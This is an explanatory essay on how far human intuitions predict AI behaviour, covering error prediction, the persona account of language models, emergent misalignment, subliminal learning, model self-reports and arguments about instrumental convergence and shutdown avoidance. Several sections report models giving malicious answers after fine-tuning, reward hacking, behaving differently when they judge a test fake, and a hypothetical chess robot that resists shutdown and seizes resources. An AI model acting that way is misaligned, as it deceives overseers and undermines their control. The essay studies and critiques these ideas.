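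They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two mistakes. Some parents saw the understandable mistakes and others saw the strange ones. The strange mistakes reduced parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to some articles, compared with 49% of the others. In the following three weeks, only about 6 of the parents who had seen strange mistakes asked Dewey a question, compared with about 15 of the others.

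Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so at least one of them misjudged it. But a parent who knows nothing about how Dewey works may be sensible to worry when it confuses car seats with baby food. Dreyfuss and Raux accept this and don't claim that projection is always a mistake. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about an AI task by task would avoid misleading assumptions but learn more slowly. Whether projection helps depends on how closely the AI's difficulties match human ones.

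### How far human and machine difficulty differ

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts well, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Engineers call this Moravec's paradox.

The match is closer in language models, though far from complete. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and everyday tasks such as reorganising a list. With few exceptions, models did worse on questions that people expected to be harder. This seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux's result, but Zhou and colleagues used a much wider range of difficulty. Their additions had up to 100 digits, while Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics problems all came from school tests.

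*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that models failed more often on the kinds of logic problems that people fail, especially those that were abstract or conflicted with expectations about the world. The models' confidence was also related to how long people took to answer.

Even so, Zhou and colleagues found that the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. In Meta's LLaMA family, no model got 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. A user who has seen a model add two 50-digit numbers will naturally trust it to add 3913 and 92, and may not check the answer. So people can use their own sense of a question's difficulty to estimate roughly how often a model will fail, but not to find questions that are safe to leave unchecked.

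The people who checked the models' answers often missed errors. Earlier models often gave no real answer, which is easy to notice, while later ones more often gave wrong answers that looked plausible. People could tell which questions were hard, but they still accepted many wrong answers to them. Mistakes were both rare and easy to catch only for simple additions and a wider range of anagrams.

Zhou and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4, but no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Newer models no longer make some of these errors. According to *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, GPT-5 made no mistakes on a deliberately tricky reading test, while people did worse than a range of models when they couldn't easily reread the text. Human difficulty can't predict a model's mistakes on a test where it makes none.

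People and AI systems have also had trouble with different tasks in more practical work. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues of AI agents doing tasks on real computers. Tasks that people find simple were often hard for the agents, while some that people find demanding were easier for them. Dreyfuss and Raux also note that ChatGPT passed an MBA course exam but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Someone who had seen only the exam result would probably not have thought to check its counting.

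### Pictures that fool a network

People can sometimes predict a machine's strange mistakes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 abstract patterns that an image-recognition network had confidently mistaken for familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, people chose between the network's label and a label from one of the other patterns, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time.

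A random wrong label is often easy to reject. An orange and yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, whatever features the network used to label it. In a harder version, people chose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". For 71% of the patterns, they still picked the first choice more often than chance. When people chose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

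Zhou and Firestone had told these people to "think like a machine". They asked another group only what each picture looked like, and this group agreed with the network about as often. People could therefore predict the network by reporting their own impressions, without trying to imagine how it processes pictures.

There was good reason to expect this, because the network had learned from photographs labelled by people and so had partly learned to respond to the same colours and shapes as they do. But people can't see the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues studied, so they have no impression to report. Zhou and Firestone also tested some altered pictures, but the changes were visible. For example, some were handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed. For 73% of these digits, people guessed the network's wrong answer more often than chance would predict. This is a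 fairly weak test, because people can beat chance and still be wrong most of the time.

### What helps people predict better

A record of past results would have helped participants in several of these experiments. If the students in Zurich had known that the network landed safely 60% of the time, they could have done as well or slightly better by always answering "success". Participants who knew that ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right would probably have done better by forecasting 82% for every problem than by judging each one separately.

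An AI's overall record isn't enough for deciding which work to give it, because it hides differences between tasks. Participants in the experiment with blue and green problems needed a separate record for each colour. They had one by the end, yet a third of those who met "Morgan" still gave it every problem. A record on some tasks can also fail to predict how an AI behaves on new ones, as Phan and colleagues found with cheating, and it may be out of date once the developer releases a new model.

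Presenting an AI neutrally helped some people use their records better. Developers have a reason not to do this, because a name and a friendly manner make people trust a product more. Dreyfuss and Raux warn that these features also encourage people to expect an AI to succeed and fail where a person would, so the developer may lose that trust when the AI makes a mistake no person would make. They tested the neutral presentation in a session of about 15 minutes, so we don't know whether the benefit would last through months of use.

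Practice at the task may not improve people's predictions. The better players in Zurich predicted neither pilot more accurately than the weaker players did, and practice might even do harm by making people more confident. But Kandul and colleagues didn't control who became good at the game, so a training programme could have a different effect.

Explanations are often proposed as a way to make AI systems more predictable, but understanding a system doesn't necessarily help people predict it. In *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this with a system that answers questions about pictures. The explanations available at the time didn't help people predict its answers or its failures. People did improve when they could become familiar with the system's behaviour, even without being told how it worked.

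Developers could also change the AI. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models to make fewer mistakes on questions people find easy, and to decline questions the models are likely to get wrong. Training has often done the opposite, because the people who rate a model's answers tend to give lower ratings to those that sound unsure.

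## Language models trained on human writing

People have a better reason to compare themselves with a language model than with natural selection, because the model learned from human writing, and imitation is one of the three causal reasons to expect similarity. But imitation can copy some things and leave out others, as a parrot copies "good night" without wishing anyone well. It is hard to work out what a language model has copied besides the words.

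### From predicting words to answering questions

Developers call the first stage of training pre-training. The model takes in the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum discussion, and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Its loss for that word is

loss = −ln(probability it gave to the word that actually came next)

The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the right word a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 if it gave the word 1%. Training reduces this loss over a huge amount of text.

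The people who wrote this text had beliefs and aims, and a model that captures some of them can predict the words better. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a model that had only been pre-trained. The model completed a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To complete such a story well, a model needs some way to track what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

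A model at this stage can continue any kind of text. Developers can turn it into a basic assistant by giving it the transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant and having it write the assistant's next reply. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to produce more of the replies they prefer.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe the result in terms of *personas*, which are characters that a model produces in its text, each with its own traits and manner. On their account, the model learns to produce many personas in pre-training, and fine-tuning selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. They don't claim to have invented this idea. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, for example, argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role.

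The loss measures only the probabilities, so it doesn't by itself favour a humanlike calculation over a different one that gives the same probabilities. The model may have learned something like human thinking, since human thinking produced the text, or it may have found another way to predict the same words.

### Humanlike answers from other methods

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer. Another part used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

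The model had probably learned to add from seeing many sums and to explain addition from seeing many explanations. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method it used to add.

Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted some unhuman mistakes from how models learn. They reasoned in 2023 that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. They then asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person who applied the rule letter by letter could decode both, though they might also be quicker with a familiar sentence. The researchers later found the same tendency in o1, a reasoning model, although o1 did much better overall.

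McCoy and colleagues made a successful prediction by reasoning from the training process, not by asking what they would find hard themselves. A biologist can similarly predict that a bat will chase a pebble by reasoning from echoes.

People easily forget about the training process when a language model writes fluently. Reinecke points out that even babies treat communication as a sign of agency, and often give it more weight than whether something looks like a typical agent.

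### The character and the actor

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to an actor who can predict what a character will do without being that character. For example, an actor playing a drunk has to stay sober enough to remember the lines. If the comparison is right, a user who gets to know the Assistant may learn very little about the model that produces it.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrated the difference between a character and a model with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays the game thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot can answer the questions without having settled on an object. If the user returns to the same point and asks it again to reveal the answer, it may name a different object that also fits everything it has said. Someone who imagined playing the game herself would assume that there was one object all along. (A newer model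 that writes notes before it answers could choose an object in its notes.)

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what lies behind the Assistant. At one end, the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, holds that the model has alien aims of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. At the other end, the "operating system" view holds that the model has no aims and merely runs the Assistant, as a computer runs a simulation. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which persona appears, for instance whichever keeps the user talking longest.

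A human actor has a life and opinions apart from the roles they play. Marks and colleagues looked at what language models produce outside conversations and mostly found nothing comparable. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it treated them as part of a computer file and produced the rest of the file.

They also found an exception. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin. Heads meant that the model would calculate a probability with dice, and tails meant that it would help poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the message as the user rather than as the Assistant, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. They found the same tendency across 50 versions with different tasks, whereas the model before fine-tuning typically gave each side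 about 50%.

This could mean that the model has preferences beyond those of the character, or that fine-tuning taught the model to expect its conversations to turn out harmless. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations show which view is right.

Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that nobody can take ChatGPT's perspective because it has no emotions, values or interests, and therefore no perspective to take. She contrasts it with a character in a novel, whose goals a reader can imagine because the author has given the character certain traits. Marks and colleagues would answer that the Assistant is very like such a character. A reader can predict what Sherlock Holmes will do next without believing that he exists. Similarly, they think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, even though it may be a mistake to attribute them to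 the model.

The persona account has trouble explaining behaviour that doesn't suit any character. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed its answer. Other models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a consistent character and failing, just as an author who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write a scientist who makes the same mistake.

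This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test. If humanlike behaviour counts in its favour and unhuman behaviour counts as a failed attempt at humanlike behaviour, little could count against it. The account is easier to test when it is used to make predictions. For example, it implies that adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the training text should make the Assistant behave better. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues that found this, and also found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs made the Assistant behave worse.

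### A workspace inside the model

Some researchers have looked for similarities to people in a model's internal workings as well as in its text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compares Anthropic's models with global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. According to the theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes that a person isn't aware of. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it. People can put this information into words, hold it in mind on purpose and reason with it step by step.

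A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. To find out which words a layer was preparing the model to use, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a slight change in the layer's numbers would affect the final layer, for the current word and all later ones:

*J* = average of (change in final layer / change in this layer)

They averaged over a thousand pieces of text to find what those numbers generally disposed the model to say, rather than what it happened to say once. Applying *J* to a layer's numbers gives a ranked list of words. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it counted to five, and the lists for its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

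When the researchers then suppressed this part of the model's processing, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of its processing happened outside this part, as most of the brain's processing happens outside the workspace.

They don't claim that the model has the same structure as a brain. In the brain, information circulates in loops, whereas a language model passes it through the layers once for each word. It is also unclear whether the model has anything like the sudden competition by which information enters the human workspace. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, Dehaene and Naccache, mention in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the paper changed while they were discussing it with Anthropic,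 partly in response to their questions.

The text that models learn from doesn't contain a workspace, so they can't have copied one directly. But learning to predict people's words might have led a model to something like the process that produces them. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that a workspace would be useful to any system that has to work something out once and then use the result in many ways. If models developed one for that reason, it would be a case of convergence, which gives no reason to expect similarities that this function doesn't require. The researchers chose which properties to test based on what is known about people, so their study was more likely to find a humanlike structure than an unfamiliar one.

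### Emergent misalignment

A result that Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 tests several of these ideas. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of a request for computer code followed by code with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws. The researchers then asked the models about other subjects. The answers included a statement that AIs should enslave humans and, in response to a question about an annoying husband, a suggestion to bake him muffins with antifreeze in them.

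The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly harmful or malicious answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

Before publishing, they had also asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The researchers rated the actual results highly surprising, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. After publication, some people said the result was obvious. Owain Evans, who led the project, replied that researchers who hadn't known the result did not expect it, as *On Emergent Misalignment* records.

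Whether a human analogy would have predicted the result depends on which human one imagines. A programmer who had to write flawed code for a month would probably get bored or annoyed but wouldn't start to admire Hitler, so someone who imagined being in the model's place would have got it wrong. Someone who instead imagined reading the code and asked what sort of person would give it to a user without a warning might well have thought of someone malicious.

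Marks and colleagues recommend the second question. They compare fine-tuning to gathering evidence about a character. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the model starts with three possible characters for the Assistant, and that each hides a flaw in its code at a different rate:

| | Helpful expert | Careless coder | Malicious coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hidden flaw in each answer | 1% | 20% | 50% |
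| Probability before fine-tuning | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| After one flawed answer | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| After two | 2% | 38% | 60% |
| After three | Under 0.1% | 20% | 80% |

The malicious coder becomes the most likely character after only two flawed answers. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters would have provided it, and the probabilities would hardly have changed. Betley and colleagues also tested this by changing the requests so that users wanted insecure code for teaching, while leaving the code the same. The model showed no misalignment.

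Another experiment fits the same account. Models fine-tuned to use outdated bird names began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, when a person who used those names would probably have lived. They gave the number of US states as 38.

But the comparison with evidence fails in other ways. In the table, three examples are enough, but The Decoder reports that models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. Even after 6,000, most answers were normal. Betley and colleagues' model also refused to provide a recipe for napalm, which would be unusual for a villain who wants to enslave humanity. Evans told Quanta Magazine that such models are "not coherent".

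Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested copies of their models saved during fine-tuning and found that the misalignment also appears late. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before any misalignment appeared, so stopping early usually prevented it. If the models had been inferring what sort of character writes such code, their character should have changed as they learned to write the code.

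### What happens inside, and how often

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a second network to break the model's activity into about 2.1 million patterns, or features. They compared these features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened the ones that had increased most, one at a time, to see what each did. Strengthening one of them, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

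In ordinary text, this feature is active in quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text connected with similar features in four other models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening one of the features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

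This is good evidence that the models were imitating characters from human writing. Wang and colleagues also found that training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A person who had really come to hate humanity would be much harder to reform.

The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 openly available models and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. They concluded that larger models are more susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that models varied widely, but with no clear relationship to size.

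Any unusual training may also produce some of the measured misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unusual material. It gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. These rates are similar to the 5.9% for insecure code, but they come from a different model and scoring method. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers in several reasonable ways, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

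A fair test therefore compares versions of the same model trained on insecure code and on secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein ran this test and found a large difference in some models. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". It wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions the further objection that developers rarely train a model on such narrow data without mixing in ordinary examples.

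### A trait passed on through numbers

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and these models became misaligned too. A human reader could guess why, since people who keep mentioning 666 tend to have a reason. Later in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that numbers with no such associations could also pass on a trait, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Their method works as follows:

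1. Tell a model, the "teacher", that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Throw out any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the "student", on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

Students trained this way named the teacher's favourite animal more often than before. Some answered with remarks such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

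No human analogy would have predicted this. Someone who copied out thousands of numbers chosen by a cat lover wouldn't become fonder of cats. The persona account wouldn't have predicted it either, because nobody could tell from a list such as 845, 778, 982 which animal its author likes.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed only between models with the same starting point, or very similar ones. An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*. The numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*, and its fondness for cats depends on *b* alone. The teacher is a copy of this model with *b* raised by 0.1, so its *a* + *b* is also 0.1 higher. The student starts as the original model. Training it to write the teacher's numbers raises *a* and *b* by 0.05 each, because both affect the numbers equally, and the increase in *b* makes the student fonder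 of cats. In a model with a different starting point, the weights that affect the numbers may not affect its fondness for cats.

Cloud and colleagues proved something similar for a teacher whose weights differ slightly from the student's. The proof doesn't directly cover a teacher that has only been given an instruction about cats, because the instruction doesn't change its weights.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a method of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small adjustment that is added to them. The adjustment's rank limits how complex it can be. A liking for cats passed best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. The effect faded at much higher or lower ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights directly.

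The student's preference also depended on details of its instructions that wouldn't change a person's preference, such as the name it was given. Nief and colleagues trained a student to like wolves while its instructions began "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". With the same instructions in the test, it named wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the instructions, it named them in about 13%. For another student, trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT, the rate was 97.9% with those instructions and 0.9% with instructions that called it Qwen.

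In subliminal learning, the useful analogy is between the teacher and student models, which behave alike because they started as copies of each other. Knowing this helps a researcher more than imagining herself in the student's place.

### What models report about themselves

If models could reliably describe how they work, people wouldn't need to guess. Some of their reports are surprisingly accurate. Evans's group trained a model on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 instead of a certain $50. None of the examples contained words like "risk", but the model afterwards described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking". The model trained on insecure code rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment with human values at 40 out of 100. The alignment rating led the researchers to look for wider misalignment.

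Other self-reports are plainly false. Marks and colleagues quote Claude Sonnet 4.5 attributing a craving for sugar to what "our ancestors" ate. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. These descriptions would be true of many of the people whose writing the models learned from.

A model's reports of hidden motives can also come from human writing. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, then let the model finish the sentence. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories and essays about dangerous AI. The researchers think it extremely unlikely that Claude's fine-tuning gave it any such goal.

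People also give confident but mistaken accounts of themselves, like the shoppers who said they chose stockings for the quality of the knit. Claude did something similar when it gave the usual explanation for how it added 36 and 59. But Claude, unlike the shoppers, is not human, and it described a method people use rather than its own.

Researchers can sometimes check a report by looking inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "secretly" and "trick" in the middle layers of a model trained to write malicious code. They also found that a model sometimes represented a test scenario as "fake" or "fictional" without mentioning this in its answer. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously, so anyone relying on its original answers would have overestimated its safety.

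This check has limits too. The method finds only what a model is disposed to put into words, so it could miss processing like the rough estimate in Claude's addition. It mostly finds ideas that the model can express in a single word or part of a word, and it produces little interpretable output in about the first third of the layers. Marks and colleagues add that features with a humanlike meaning may be the easiest to find, which would make models look more humanlike than they are.

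### Denying an ability because it works differently

People can also make the opposite mistake and decide that a model lacks an ability because it doesn't work as a person does. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that critics often compare machines with an exaggerated picture of human performance. For example, they may dismiss a network for relying on shortcuts without checking how often people use them in the same task.

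Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of this bias. In one, a researcher overlooks a cause of the model's failure that is unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, early tests suggested that language models were worse than people at sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave a large model a few examples first, it did about as well as the people or better.

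In the other form, the model succeeds, but the researcher refuses to count the success because the model didn't use a human method. For example, Claude adds 36 and 59 without carrying the 1, but it would be strange to conclude from this that Claude can't add them.

The horse Clever Hans got sums right by an unhuman method, but his case doesn't justify dismissing a language model's ability because its method is also unhuman. His method was flawed because it worked only in the presence of someone who knew the answer. A researcher can check whether a model's method is similarly limited by changing the numbers or the wording and seeing if the model still succeeds, even if its method is unlike her own.

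Assumptions about people also affect which tests researchers choose. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that humanlike language about models was common and becoming more so. They grant that such language is often useful, but they are concerned about the assumptions behind it, such as that a model should reason in ordinary language or that tests written for people are a good way to measure it. An exam for lawyers leaves out abilities that every lawyer has, so a model could pass it and still lack one of them.

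Gupta and colleagues make a related criticism of research on humanlike misbehaviour. In some tests for deception, researchers ask a model to play a role and then count what it says in that role as deceptive, although it may only be following instructions. Gupta and colleagues accept words such as "deception" when the evidence supports them. A researcher can show that a model produces false statements from its answers alone. To claim that it *intends* to deceive, she also has to rule out role-play and confusion, and to claim that she has found the cause, she has to change something inside the model and observe what happens.

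## Whether fears about AI are themselves anthropomorphic

People who think advanced AI is dangerous and people who think it isn't often accuse each other of projecting human traits onto AI. Yudkowsky and Soares suspected that Schmidhuber had pictured a person when he hoped an AI would find humanity interesting. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the fearful side makes this mistake, and wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

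### The dominance objection

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal. By this definition, intelligence doesn't supply the goal. Many humans are clever and also want to beat their rivals, because both traits came from natural selection, which is a competition. Cleverness and ambition go together in the species we know best, but the cleverness didn't cause the ambition. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from Pinker's 2018 book, compares the fear of AI to a worry that jets, which already fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off cattle.

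The machine learning researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank, and rank helped them have children. AI systems have no such ancestors, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador add that intelligence and dominance don't always go together even in animals. Orangutans are clever but mostly solitary, and the females don't seek to dominate each other. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. If we had descended from elephants, we might expect a more intelligent machine to be more cooperative.

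This objection uses the same reasoning as Yudkowsky's argument against introspection. A woman might imagine being a very capable machine that takes orders from slower creatures, and find that she would want to overthrow them. Primate evolution is a cause of her wish, and the machine has no such cause.

But the objection removes only one reason to expect machines to seek power. LeCun and Zador go further, saying that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it. Developers set a selection criterion, though, and Sims's falling creatures and the models that open answer files show that behaviour can meet the criterion without being what the developers wanted. Language models also learn from the writing of people, who did evolve, so a model could take on an ambitious persona without having evolved itself.

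### Seeking power because it is useful

The best-known argument for expecting machines to seek power doesn't mention ambition. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, presented it in March 2008 with the example of a robot that plays chess. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), gives roughly this reasoning:

1. The robot chooses the actions that it expects to win the most games of chess.
2. If someone switches it off, it will win no more games.
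3. A sufficiently capable robot can foresee this and may find a way to prevent it.
4. By its own goal, it does better by preventing the shutdown than by allowing it.
5. More computers and energy would also help it win games, so it has a reason to acquire them, and no reason to care who loses them.

Almost any other goal could replace chess. The robot needs no fear of death and no pleasure in owning things.

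The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else, and a final goal for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that agents with very different final goals would share several instrumental ones, such as continuing to exist, keeping their present goals, thinking better and acquiring resources.

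Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He thinks an AI could be less like us than an alien would be, because an alien would have evolved and so would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its young. An AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, though it would still need to exist to do that.

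The argument's defenders have sometimes made it sound more humanlike than it is. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), the paper behind the talk, uses the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word suggests an urge that an agent might struggle to resist. Most people file a tax return because not filing would interfere with their other plans, but we wouldn't normally call that a drive. In the talk, Omohundro also says that the chess robot would behave like a human sociopath, though no step of his argument depends on this comparison.

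Pinker separately argues that stories in which an AI pursues a harmless goal too literally, for example by turning everyone into paper clips, are self-refuting. He says they require an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter at will but too stupid to understand what its makers meant, and people foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it.

Pinker's point about testing is reasonable, though it depends on whether tests can reveal how a system will behave once it has more power. His point about understanding conflicts with his own distinction between intelligence and motivation. A machine might understand exactly what its makers meant and still not be motivated to do it, just as a lawyer can understand what a contract's drafters intended and argue for a different reading. Pinker needs a further reason to think that a machine that understands people's intentions will act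 on them.

### What kind of agent the argument assumes

The chess argument assumes a particular kind of agent, though not one with human emotions. Omohundro's robot has a goal that extends into the future, plans how to reach it, and has few other goals. A robot whose only goal was to win its present game would have much less reason to avoid being off tomorrow. One that also had the goal of obeying its owner might let her switch it off.

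Omohundro argues that capable systems will come to resemble consistent maximisers even if they don't start that way. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could spend all her money on petrol driving in circles between them. A system that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. Bostrom's paper gives grounds to doubt that this reason is always strong. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that never bets runs little risk of this, and fixing its beliefs may take more resources than it saves.

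Bostrom also describes how a maximiser with a modest goal might behave. Suppose an AI's goal is to make exactly 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again, and then a third time, in case it has made a mistake. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking uses up nothing the AI values, it has no reason to stop.

Hardly anyone would behave like this, so the example is unlikely to come from projecting human traits onto AI. Its agent is much more like the ideal decision-maker of economics textbooks than like a person. The same kind of model predicts the behavior of jewel wasps well once a biologist has specified the agent, its goal and its options. Nobody has yet specified the goal for future AI systems, and the argument is supposed to work even if nobody does.

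### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to make precise the claim that an AI with "almost any goal" would seek power. It cites Pinker, LeCun and Zador for the suspicion that fears of power-seeking AI come from anthropomorphism, and then proves a result that refers to no human traits.

They represent the world as a set of states connected by actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can. In a simple case, one can count the goals directly.

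Suppose that there are four states in which the agent could stay forever, that one of them is shutdown, and that the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. The four states can receive the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 24 different orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, so the agent would avoid it in the other 18. With *n* such states, the share of orders that favour avoiding shutdown is

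1 − 1/*n*

Turner and colleagues proved a more general version. Take any reward function in an environment with suitable symmetries, and all the functions that can be made by swapping its rewards between states. For at least half of these functions, avoiding shutdown is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three quarters in a small example like the one above. It adds that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the player to die immediately.

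Turner and colleagues define *power* as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in shutdown can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in can expect 2/3, because it picks the better one. Power in this sense means having options, which an agent could use equally well to save whales or to rule people.

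"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that its result covers only agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. It says there is not yet a formal understanding of when seeking power would disempower anyone else. It also notes that designers don't choose reward functions at random.

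### Criticisms of the inference

That last point is central to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make this person a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of rearranging the numbers favour a crime. But listing more crimes doesn't make a decent person more likely to have been a criminal. So we can learn little about an AI by counting reward functions unless its training was about equally likely to produce any of them.

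Thorstad also shows that the count of states depends heavily on how one divides up the world. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

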